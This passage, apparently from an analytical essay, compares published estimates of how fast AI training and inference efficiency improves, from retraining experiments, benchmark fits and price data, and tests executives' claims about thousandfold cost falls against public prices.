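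The yearly saving is e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6x.

The slope k appears in an exponent, so small errors in it produce large errors in the rate. The three families have slopes of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, which separately give rates of 5x, 4x and 20x a year. Allowing for the uncertainty within each family, the range is 1x to 50x. The central estimate depends on only twelve models, four per family, all from one company.

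The paper's authors are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to leave it out. They also tried other ways of fitting the data:

| Method | Yearly saving | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Slope from three families, most capable models | 6x | 1x–50x |
| Slope from three families, models with the highest b | 9x | 3x–40x |
| Slope from all models, most capable models | 2.7x | 1.1x–6.5x |
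| Slope from all models, models with the highest b | 3.5x | 2.6x–4.8x |
| Single regression on compute and release date | 20x | 7x–40x |
| Least compute at each capability level | 10x | 2x–400x |

The two low results have a known bias. If k is estimated from all models together, the better methods in later models make compute look more valuable than it is, so less of the improvement is attributed to algorithms. The regression behind the 20x result has to separate the effects of compute and time, which is hard because compute and methods improved together. Like the 2024 paper, it also assumes that quality depends only on the date, so Whitfill's objection applies to it.

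In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measure capability by time horizon, a metric developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute and measure the slope of that relationship within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families.

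Once the slope is known, the rate of algorithmic progress can be calculated from the growth in horizons and training compute. In a hypothetical example, if ten times as much compute triples the horizon, and horizons triple in a year, effective compute must have grown tenfold that year. If training compute grew 4x, algorithms account for the remaining 2.5x. The result is sensitive to the slope. If ten times as much compute only doubled the horizon, the same tripling would take about 38 times as much effective compute, leaving 9.6x for algorithms.

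Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5x a year. Epoch AI's newsletter lists the result as 3x, with a 95% interval of 2x to 40x. A single slope fits both model families well across about four orders of magnitude of compute, although the gains level off for the largest models. One reason may be that Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same text, which left its largest model with little data for its size. The fit improved when Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this.

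That may partly explain why Llama 3.1 produced such a high rate in the Rosetta Stone paper. If the largest model's training used compute inefficiently, the family's slope would look too shallow and the role of algorithms too large. Another problem is that Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other tests, and they measured those of the Llama models less carefully than METR usually does. They do not regard the evidence from two families as decisive.

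### The least compute at each level

The highest public estimates come from fitting lines to data on the training compute of released models. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models released from 2023 to 2025 with the Intelligence Index, a combined test score from the firm Artificial Analysis. Scher sets a series of thresholds on the index and, for each one, fits a line through the record lows in the compute used to reach it.

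The mean of the lines' logarithmic slopes, using weights he chose by judgement, is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or about 60x. The median is 16x. After taking earlier studies into account, he expects 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. All of these are catch-up rates and include some gains from post-training.

The mean is high largely because of one threshold, an index score of 45, where the line falls about 30,000x a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the record to reach that score, in February 2025. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had reached the same score with far less compute, according to the estimates Scher used. The line is so steep because Grok 3 used much more compute than the score required, not because Anthropic discovered a huge saving in that week. With Scher's weights, leaving out this threshold lowers the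 mean from 57x to about 25x a year.

Short gaps between releases can give even stranger results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that careless extrapolation could turn this into a yearly efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times. That calculation treats the fivefold gap as a month of progress, but the two laboratories had worked on these models at the same time, so the gap is a difference between developers.

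Underestimates of compute also tend to distort a line fitted to the records more than overestimates do, because a model whose estimate is too low may be wrongly counted as a record, while one whose estimate is too high usually drops out of the calculation. Scher found that a few mistaken entries had pushed an early version of his result to about 200x, and he corrected them by hand. He also checked whether individual models still had too much influence. Without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the weighted mean was 44x and the median was still 16x.

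The median is therefore the better summary of his data. A few outliers can't easily account for it, and most of the thresholds he relied on gave at least 10x a year. The Rosetta Stone paper applied the same method to its own capability scale and found a median of about 10x, with results from 2x to 400x.

Still, some of the 16x may not be a real saving in computation. Developers may have tuned later models more closely to the tests. Many later models also reason at length before they answer, so they reach a given score with less training but use more computation when they run. And some developers may have distilled their models from larger ones. Scher includes distilled models because he wants to know how soon others can match a capability. That is sensible for his question, but it makes his rate a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

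### Comparing two models directly

Ho also gives an example that requires very little statistical analysis. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, took about the same training compute as GPT-3, from 2020. It scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and professional subjects. Measuring the progress between them requires estimating how much compute the older methods would have needed to reach the newer model's score.

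Ho starts with the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's earlier GPT models, excluding those trained to reason. Extending that relationship to gpt-oss-20b's score gives an estimate of how much compute an older kind of model would have needed to reach it. Dividing that estimate by the compute OpenAI used gives the total saving, and spreading it over the years between the models gives a yearly rate. Epoch AI's newsletter puts that rate at 2x to 5x per year.

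The two models are just over five years apart, so the low end of the range implies a total saving of about 37x and the high end about 4,300x. These totals differ by a factor of more than 100, but the yearly rates differ by a factor of only 2.5. A yearly rate is therefore much more reliable when calculated over a long gap than a short one. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were only a month apart, so converting the fivefold difference between them to a yearly rate gave an absurd result.

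The example has weaknesses too. The curve for the older GPT models mixes models from different years, so it already contains some algorithmic progress. That makes compute look more productive than it was and biases the estimated rate downwards. The estimate is also biased upwards, because OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to reason, unlike the models on the curve, and may have used outputs from larger models. A single test is also a narrow measure of capability.

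Scher made a similar comparison over a much shorter period. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months apart, and the newer model scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute. That works out to a roughly 40-fold reduction in training compute per year. But only the newer model was a reasoning model, and Scher notes that it cost more to use because its answers were much longer.

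The two pairs come from different periods, so both rates could be right if progress had become much faster. The shorter comparison could also reflect a single large improvement that will not recur every seven months, and two pairs of models are too few to show which explanation is right.

### Insider claims and the public range

Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's newsletter, is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. This is higher than his 2024 estimate partly because it covers post-training, which the older data didn't include. He adds that he might give different numbers on a different day.

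| Source | Models | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023, pre-training only | 2.8x | 1.5x–64x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | 3x–3.5x | 2x–40x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Up to late 2025 | 6x | 1x–50x |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | Recent models, all training | 10x | 2x–50x |
| Scher | 2023–2025, catch-up | 16x or 60x; overall guess 20x | 2x–200x |

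The developers' figures for training compute all fit within these ranges where they can be compared. Aschenbrenner's 3.2x and Amodei's 4x are close to the two lowest central estimates and below the other three. The same is true of the roughly 3.2x implied by OpenAI's claim for GPT-4.5, if that claim refers to training compute. Meta's gain of more than 10x in a year is above most of the central estimates, but even the faster reading of Meta's claim, 21x, is inside every range in the table. xAI's 6x can't be compared with the estimates because it has no time period.

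These estimates give no sign that insiders exaggerate the fall in training compute. Amodei and Aschenbrenner, the two who gave a rate for the whole field, are on the low side of the newer public estimates. But this agreement only weakly supports their numbers, because the public ranges are wide enough to include 2x or 40x as well. The figures are also not independent of each other. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both cite Epoch AI's work, and Ho cites Amodei as support for rapid progress. Scher also relies on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, so an error in those could affect several of the public figures.

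## Experiments that retrain old and new methods

A laboratory that adopts a better design has often bought more chips and gathered newer text in the same year, so a researcher who studies its released models can only infer how much each change contributed. An experimenter can instead train models with an old method and a new one on the same data and count the FLOP each needs to reach the same result. Whitfill's objection about the link between a laboratory's methods and its scale does not apply to these experiments, because the experimenter chooses the scale.

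Experiments have weaknesses too. Large training runs are expensive, so academic groups work with models thousands of times smaller than commercial ones. The new method will also look better than it is if the experimenter tunes it more carefully than the old one.

### Image recognition from 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown ran an early experiment of this kind, measuring how much compute later designs needed to match AlexNet, the neural network that set off the current wave of interest in the field in 2012. AlexNet put the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of the photographs in a standard test. Hernandez and Brown retrained later designs on the same photographs, mostly from public code, and counted the FLOP each used to reach that score. The best design of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet.

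That design, EfficientNet, made 22 times fewer passes through the training photographs, and each pass took half as much computation. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass took about 2.6 times as much computation, so the total fell by a factor of only 4.3.

Hernandez and Brown's trend, a halving every 16 months, equals 1.68x a year, the rate Amodei started from before he guessed 4x. He knew the work at first hand. In *AI and efficiency*, OpenAI's shorter account of the result, Hernandez and Brown thank him, among others, for conversations or feedback. Their rate is lower than every central estimate for language models in the previous section, but most of the researchers with whom they discussed the 44x figure found it surprisingly high.

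The result depends on some seemingly minor choices. Many of the later designs first matched AlexNet when the training schedule cut the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments a model makes at each step. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule, which often raised the measured efficiency by 2x to 4x without much effect on final accuracy. AlexNet's own training also ran longer than necessary, reaching 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. Stopping there would have reduced the measured gain from 44x to 30x, and the yearly rate over seven years from about 1.7x to 1.6x.

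Progress was faster on other tasks. In English-to-French translation, a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, beat a system from three years earlier using 61 times less training compute. That is about 4x a year, so Amodei could have taken his later figure from the same paper. Hernandez and Brown also found that the compute needed fell eightfold in one year for the board game Go and fivefold within a few months for the video game Dota 2. They warned that the game results came from single research groups over short periods and should not be compared directly with the trends for images and translation.

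### Replacing one component at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did similar work for language models. They trained a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, then replaced one component with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer component | Compute multiplier |
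|---|---|
| AdamW, a method of adjusting the parameters, instead of the simpler SGD | 1.87x |
| Rescaling the inputs of each layer instead of its outputs | 1.87x |
| Rotary encoding, a way to mark the position of each token | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU, a newer mathematical function inside each layer | 1.17x |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Less than 1.05x |

These savings do not simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four improvements together, they measured a 1.33x loss of efficiency, whereas multiplying the individual losses gives 3.43x. They suggest that the parts of a design work best with one another, so an old part does worse in a new model than in the one it was designed for.

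The same error could inflate a developer's own count. If its staff remove one technique at a time from the current recipe and multiply the efficiency losses, they will overstate the total. If they instead measure each technique against the recipe in use when they added it, multiplying the gains gives the correct total, at least at the scale of the test. Amodei does not say which way Anthropic measures its compute multipliers. In the published literature, Gundlach and colleagues found that the paper proposing an improvement usually reports a much larger gain than later papers that test it.

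Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older design that processes text in order, carrying a summary forward from token to token. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the Transformer was 6.28 times as efficient (7.9 times in a later version of the paper). They then combined this gain with estimates from other papers: 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, 3x for better datasets, and 1.6x for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The combined gain was about 60x, while Ho and colleagues' rate implied about 22,000x.

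### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap to the tiny amount of training compute, 10¹⁵ FLOP. They trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million and 11 million parameters respectively, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute and was 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

Between those two points, compute rises thirtyfold and the advantage grows about fourfold, or roughly 2.6x for each tenfold increase in compute. If the advantage kept growing at that rate, it would reach about 18,000x at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues' fuller calculation, which also includes mixture-of-experts models, gives a similar total.

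| Training compute (FLOP) | Total gain over an LSTM | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6.28x | Experiment |
| 3 × 10¹⁶ | 26x | Experiment |
| 1.3 × 10²² (typical of leading models in 2023) | 6,930x | Extrapolation and other papers |
| 2 × 10²³ (typical of leading models in 2025) | 21,400x | Extrapolation and other papers |

Two changes account for 91% of the 21,400x gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributes 846x. The Chinchilla rule contributes nearly 10x, because developers following the previous rule built models that were too large for their data, a mistake that wasted more compute as runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues derived the Chinchilla gain mathematically instead of running experiments. All other changes together make up the remaining 9%, a factor of about 2.5.

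The total of 6,930x from 2012 to 2023 works out to 2.23x a year, a halving time of about 10 months. Part of the gap between this rate and Ho and colleagues' 2.8x a year comes from the number of years covered. At 2.8x a year, reaching 22,000x takes about nine and a half years, whereas Gundlach and colleagues spread their total over eleven. Over nine and a half years, 6,930x would be about 2.5x a year.

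Gundlach and colleagues also estimate how much apparent progress comes from scale alone. They imagine developers who train the same modern design every year while increasing compute at the historical rate of 4.2x a year. The developers' efficiency rises by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but does not rise when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes concludes that the 8-month halving time is mostly an artefact of this kind. One reader replied that Ho and colleagues' data include models of very different sizes from the same years, which should allow a statistical fit to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, but conceded that compute and release date rise together so closely that the separation is very noisy. Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, gives the new result "quite a bit of weight" and accepts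 that statistical estimates like his own tend to assume there is no scale dependence.

### How far the extrapolation reaches

Ho also calls the extrapolation heroic. The experiments stop at about 10¹⁸ FLOP for Transformers and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the LSTM curve has to hold for more than six further orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their curves only to runs of at least 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the LSTM curve is based on runs spanning less than one order of magnitude of compute. After speaking with Gundlach, Ho reports that a shortage of computing power kept the experiments small.

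The total is very sensitive to the slope. If the Transformer's advantage grew 2x for each tenfold increase in compute instead of 2.6x, the rough calculation above would give about 3,000x at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. If it grew 3x, the calculation would give about 47,000x.

The experiments may also understate how well LSTMs can perform. Gundlach and colleagues lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9 just by turning off dropout, a setting that helps when data is scarce, and they acknowledge that further tuning at every size might narrow the gap. Tuning also helped SGD, the older method of adjusting parameters. It performed very badly until they used smaller batches of data and different settings, after which it was less than 2x behind. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little on how to scale LSTMs.

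Earlier experiments on scale dependence gave conflicting results. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models in which Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs did, and a 2022 study of translation that found little difference between several designs, including a Transformer-LSTM hybrid. Estimates of the gain when Transformers first appeared are more consistent. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain of 91x for 2017, Ho and colleagues attribute 60x to the switch to Transformers, and another group estimates 20x to 50x at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. Hernandez and Brown's figure of 61x for translation also comes from comparing a Transformer with an LSTM system.

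The experiments leave out much of what developers do. Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets, ways of dividing text into tokens, mixture-of-experts models, or post-training, and the period they studied ends in 2023, before reasoning models. They also count only FLOP, so their results leave out the benefits of techniques that make the same operations run faster or keep a large training run from failing.

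### Small laboratories and large ones

Suppose a new technique has a compute multiplier of 1.2x at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the multiplier grows by 30% with each tenfold increase in compute. A university group testing it at 10¹⁸ FLOP would report a gain of 1.2x, while a company training at 10²⁶ FLOP would see a gain of nearly 10x. Both figures would be correct, and the difference in scale would explain the company's larger one without any secret technique.

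It is unclear how often this happens. Of the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested, only the switch to Transformers clearly behaved this way. Their modern Transformer and a version with the older components improved with scale at almost the same rate. They think the benefit of newer ways of increasing the number of experts in mixture-of-experts models might depend on scale, but leave the question to future work. Epoch AI's newsletter gives another possible case from a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues, in which changes to reinforcement learning altered the slope of the training curves.

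Developers also have a better chance of finding such techniques. A group that can only train small models will probably drop an idea that doesn't help those models or even harms them. Ho's examples are training on human feedback and training to reason, which would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2 but became important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Other gains shrink or disappear as models grow. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". For example, a strict filter that keeps only the best text may help a small model but leave a large one without enough text. A developer would therefore overstate its progress if it counted every success in its small experiments, rather than only the techniques it kept in its largest runs.

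Paino's remark is the most direct evidence on this point, but it includes no numbers. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the gains found in small experiments holds at larger scale. The small experiments that academics publish will tend to overstate progress at the frontier if most of those gains disappear, and to understate it if most progress comes from methods that help more at larger scale.

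A gain can also disappear as a single model trains. The technical report on OLMo 2, an open language model, describes a training setting that seemed to halve the compute needed. The advantage vanished once the developers lowered the learning rate, as they normally would towards the end of training. A comparison made before then would have shown a false 2x gain.

### Adding up the known techniques

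One can also estimate the combined effect of improvements to Transformers since 2017 directly, without extrapolating. The 2023 paper that introduced Mamba, a rival to the Transformer, includes a comparison of an early Transformer recipe and a modern one on the same data. The modern recipe needs about 5x less compute for the same performance, which works out to a gain of 1.3x a year over the six years since the first Transformers. The comparison covers only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, so including mixture-of-experts models would raise the estimate.

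Byrnes reached a similar figure in a February 2026 essay. He excludes the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. He then estimates gains of about 3x from mixture-of-experts models and their later refinements, less than 1.5x from the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and 2x from techniques they did not cover. These multiply to about 9x, and he concludes that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 are probably worth less than 10x, or around 30% a year. He says he wrote the essay quickly and has no experience training language models.

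He treats other kinds of progress separately. Techniques for handling long texts seem very important to him, but he does not know how to quantify them. He also expects better data to have a large effect, but does not know how large. Engineering work that makes training run faster on particular chips can give perhaps a 20x gain over a careless first attempt, but the gain is limited because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity. One reader replied with figures that support this last point, showing that large training runs between 2019 and 2025 used between 30% and 55% of their chips' capacity, with no clear upward trend.

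Byrnes suspects that some insider figures count such engineering as algorithmic progress. In his example, a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and falls to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. They may record a 1.5x compute multiplier, but an outsider would see only that the company has more chips and uses them as fully as before. Anyone who multiplies the company's growth in compute by its recorded multipliers will count that 1.5x twice. Byrnes is guessing at how Amodei arrived at 4x, and he has no evidence of how Anthropic keeps its records.

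As a check on his accounting, he uses nanochat, a small language model that Andrej Karpathy trained for $73. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. By Karpathy's estimate, GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train seven years earlier. The cost therefore fell about 600-fold, or 2.5x a year, and Byrnes suggests how the total might break down:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (better data) = 600

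Only the learning algorithm and the data reduce the number of operations. On these figures, they give a saving of 40x over seven years, or about 1.7x a year, almost exactly Hernandez and Brown's rate for images. The total is reliable because someone trained the model and paid for it. The breakdown is mostly Byrnes's judgement, and he says he did not examine it closely. It also describes a model at 2019 scale, where scale-dependent improvements would have had less effect.

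Several readers thought Byrnes had left too much out. One listed about fifteen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and put the gain from one of them, a newer method of adjusting parameters called Muon, at about 2x. The reader had used an AI model to write most of the comment. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the team knew of several of these techniques and considered them important, but that the techniques were outside the period of the study. Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5x to 10x in response to such comments. It is hard to say how much further it should rise, because improvements that overlap are worth less together than the product of their individual gains.

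### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3

Ho applies the same reasoning to his own best guess of 10x a year. At that rate, methods would have become about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek's V3. Both models are Transformers. V3 uses mixture-of-experts layers and newer ways of handling attention and position, but Ho finds it hard to see how such changes could add up to a millionfold gain.

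Multiplying Byrnes's upper figure of 10x for the learning algorithm by Gundlach and colleagues' 10x for the Chinchilla correction gives 100x. How much this leaves unexplained over six years depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, as the table shows.

| Assumed yearly rate | Implied gain over six years | Unexplained after 100x |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8x (Ho and colleagues) | 480x | 5x |
| 4x (Amodei) | 4,100x | 41x |
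| 10x (Ho's best guess) | 1,000,000x | 10,000x |

If better data contributes a factor of 8, as in Byrnes's breakdown for nanochat, the known techniques are enough to explain progress of 2.8x a year. Explaining Amodei's 4x a year would require a further factor of about 5 beyond those gains, and explaining Ho's 10x a year would require more than 1,000.

Ho thinks better data accounts for most of the gain and that scale dependence also plays an important part. But the largest scale-dependent gain measured so far came from switching from LSTMs to Transformers, and GPT-2 was already a Transformer. That switch can help explain progress since 2012, but not the difference between these two models. Unless later techniques also depend strongly on scale, the only known scale-dependent gain that applies here is the Chinchilla correction, which the table already includes.

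Another answer is that the rate was lower in the past. Ho thinks progress may have sped up as post-training became more important, and Amodei gave 4x as the rate "today". Byrnes had objected that 4x a year would compound to 16,000x over the seven or so years Amodei had worked on such models, and several readers replied that the rate had been lower earlier. One suggested that the growing number of researchers could have raised it. Byrnes doubts that it rose much, because the easiest discoveries should have come first.

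Ho is not sure that his two explanations, data and scale dependence, fully account for the numbers. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress, which suggests that data is not the whole explanation. Scale dependence does not easily explain more recent progress. In February 2026, Ho observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, so developers could not have been gaining much from old techniques just by training larger models.

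## What prices show, and the claims that rest on them

The largest efficiency figures from AI developers describe the cost of using a model. Most come from Altman, who since February 2025 has cited falls of 10x, 150x, 300x, 390x and 1,000x. Outsiders can check several of these against published prices. Prices also depend on chips, profit margins and the number of tokens a model uses, so a fall in price can be much larger than the fall in training compute over the same period.

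### Altman's figures

In *Three Observations* (9 February 2025), Altman wrote that the cost of a given level of AI falls about 10x every 12 months. As evidence, he wrote that the price per token had dropped about 150x between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. In July 2025, he told a Federal Reserve conference that over the previous five years OpenAI had made a unit of intelligence cheaper by "more than a factor of 10 each year" (Lichtenberg, *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*, 2025). He expected the trend to last another five years and perhaps to accelerate, according to PPC Land (2025).

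His later figures are larger and cover shorter periods.

| Date | Stated fall | What became cheaper | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 10x every 12 months | A given level of AI | 10x |
| February 2025 | 150x in about 16 months | A token, from GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 43x |
| July 2025 | More than 10x a year for five years | A unit of intelligence | More than 10x |
| November 2025 | 300x in a year | A task on one test | 300x |
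| December 2025 | 390x in a year | A task on the same test | 390x |
| February 2026 | More than 1,000x in about 14 months | A difficult, high-quality answer | More than 370x |
| March 2026 | About 1,000x in 16 months | The same answer to a hard problem | 178x |

The early figures in the last column are for AI in general, or for tokens, while the later ones are for hard problems that OpenAI's models had only recently become able to solve. The cost of solving such problems usually drops fastest at the start, so the column doesn't show that prices began to fall much faster in late 2025.

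Altman compared his 10x with Moore's law, which he gave as 2x every 18 months, or 1.6x a year, and called the fall in AI costs "unbelievably stronger". But cheaper chips also make AI cheaper, so part of his 10x comes from progress in hardware.

In March 2026, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, similarly said that the cost of running a leading model had fallen 100-fold in 18 months while quality rose by 50%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Chairman Said AI Model Costs Fell 100-Fold in 18 Months* (2026). That cost decline is equivalent to about 22-fold a year.

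### Which model was 150 times cheaper than GPT-4

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 at $30 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $60 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). GPT-4o cost $5 and $15 at its launch in May 2024, and a new version that August cost $2.50 and $10. The smaller GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, cost $0.15 and $0.60.

| Comparison with GPT-4 | Months | Fall in input price | Fall in output price | Yearly factor |
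|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o at launch | 14 | 6x | 4x | 3.3x–4.6x |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 17 | 12x | 6x | 3.5x–5.8x |
| GPT-4o mini | 16 | 200x | 100x | 32x–53x |

Only GPT-4o mini fits Altman's figure. For a customer who sends four input tokens for every output token, the fall is exactly 150x:

(4 × $30 + $60) / (4 × $0.15 + $0.60) = $180 / $1.20 = 150

The estimated price drop depends on whether the original GPT-4 is compared with GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o was better than the original, so that comparison understates how far the price of GPT-4-level performance had fallen. GPT-4o mini scored slightly below the original on MMLU, so using it may overstate the drop. The two comparisons give a range of roughly 3x to 50x a year, which includes Altman's general figure of 10x.

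Amodei made a similar comparison in his essay on DeepSeek. He argued that better training methods also make models cheaper to run, and gave the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost about 10x less. A tenfold fall in price over 15 months is 10^(12/15), or 6.3x, a year.

That calculation uses the input price, which fell from GPT-4's $30 to $3. The output price fell from $60 to $15, which is 4x, or 3.0x a year. For a customer who sends four input tokens for every output token, the total price fell 6.7x, or 4.6x a year. That yearly rate is close to Amodei's 4x a year for training, but the match could be a coincidence, since neither company publishes its profit margin on each model.

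### The 300x and 390x falls on one test

Altman's two figures from late 2025 both come from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, publishes each model's score together with its cost per task.

| Claim | Earlier result | Later result | Fall in cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300x | o3 preview, low setting: 75.7% at $200 | GPT-5.1: 72.8% at $0.674 | 297x |
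| 390x | o3 preview, high setting: 88% at about $4,500 | GPT-5.2 Pro: 90.5% at $11.64 | 387x |

The first comparison circulated online in November 2025. Aigazine reports that Altman responded that he had "consistently underestimated" how quickly the price of intelligence falls. ARC Prize calculated the second comparison itself, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes in *GPT-5.2*.

Both claims start from the same OpenAI model, the o3 preview that ARC Prize tested in December 2024, so the 390x is not a gain on top of the 300x. The preview scored 12 points more at its high setting than at its low setting and cost about 22 times as much. The size of the later fall in cost therefore depends heavily on which setting and which later model are compared.

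The $4,500 figure is also uncertain. It is ARC Prize's estimate for a version that OpenAI had not released, so no customer had paid that price. *The Price of Progress* cites a report that OpenAI's breakthrough on the test cost about $3,000 to run. If that is also a cost per task, the cost fell by a factor of about 260 to reach $11.64.

Cheaper tokens probably explain little of the drop from $4,500 to $11.64 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro costs $168 per million output tokens and, as Willison notes, is among OpenAI's most expensive models. At that price, $11.64 buys at most 69,000 output tokens, while $4,500 would buy about 27 million. The preview must have used many times more tokens on each puzzle, unless its tokens were far more expensive than GPT-5.2 Pro's.

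Solving a puzzle with fewer tokens is an improvement in method, but it saves inference compute, not training compute. The developer may even have used more training compute to make the shorter answers possible. But Blockchain.News' *390x Cost Reduction in AI Model Training* (2025) reported that, according to Altman, the cost of training AI models had fallen by a factor of 390 in a year. Anyone relying on that headline would think OpenAI was claiming more than a hundred times the rate that Ho and colleagues had estimated for training. The site had covered the earlier claim as a fall in price, in *AI Price per Unit of Intelligence Drops 300x in One Year* (2025).

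### A thousandfold in 14 or 16 months

Altman gave his largest figure in February 2026, when he told journalists during a summit in India that the cost of a "difficult, high quality answer" had fallen more than a thousandfold "since two Decembers ago", which he put at about 14 months. Forbes India's *AI is already far more energy efficient than humans at inference* (2026) also reports that he suspected OpenAI could not repeat this in the next 14 months. He had been more optimistic in July 2025, when he thought the yearly tenfold fall might speed up.

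In March, Altman repeated the figure at an infrastructure summit held by the investment company BlackRock, this time comparing o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with GPT-5.4. According to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he described "a reduction in cost of about 1,000 X" for the same answer to a hard problem. He said o1 had come out 16 months earlier, then added that it might have been a little longer.

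The yearly rate depends on the starting date. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, the full version that December, and GPT-5.4 in March 2026. A thousandfold fall is 100x a year over the 18 months from the preview, or about 250x a year over the 15 months from the full version.

Outsiders can check the 390x but not the 1,000x, because Altman did not identify the problem or give its cost at either date. He may have been extending the ARC-AGI-1 result. That comparison also begins in December 2024, and a fall of 390x a year produces just over 1,000x in 14 months. If so, the February figure extends the 390x by two months at the same rate and adds no new evidence.

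Altman attributed the saving only partly to better models. Answering a question about electricity supply, he also credited power engineers, data-centre designers and engineers who write kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Better kernels can finish the same number of operations in less time, and a better-designed data centre can use less electricity for them. Both lower the cost of an answer without reducing training compute.

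### Removing competition and hardware from the price

*The Price of Progress*, a November 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and three colleagues, estimates how much of the fall in prices comes from better algorithms. It covers three tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). For each model, Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the number of tokens used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged per token. They took the token counts from Epoch AI and the prices from copies of the Artificial Analysis website archived between April 2024 and October 2025.

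This gives the cost of running the whole test, including any long reasoning. They then fitted the equation

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. The constant β₁ measures how much more a higher score costs, and β₂ how fast the cost of a fixed score changes. The main results include only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

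| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, adjusted for hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x (2.4x–11.5x) | 4.6x (2.2x–9.6x) | 3.2x (1.5x–6.8x) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7x (5.3x–25.9x) | 4.7x (1.9x–11.3x) | 3.3x (1.4x–7.9x) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7x (0.7x–32x) | Too few models | Too few models |

The figures are yearly falls in cost, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the first column as 5x to 10x a year, although the SWE-bench Verified result is based on only 13 data points and is consistent with no fall.

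They first set aside the effects of competition by looking only at open-weight models, which any company can host. The hardware adjustment then uses an estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30% a year. For GPQA Diamond this gives

4.602 × 0.7 = 3.22

and for the mock AIME

4.680 × 0.7 = 3.28

Multiplying by 0.7 is the same as dividing by 1.43. The whole fall in price therefore breaks down roughly as follows:

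GPQA Diamond: 1.15 (competition and other differences) × 1.43 (hardware) × 3.2 (algorithms) ≈ 5.3

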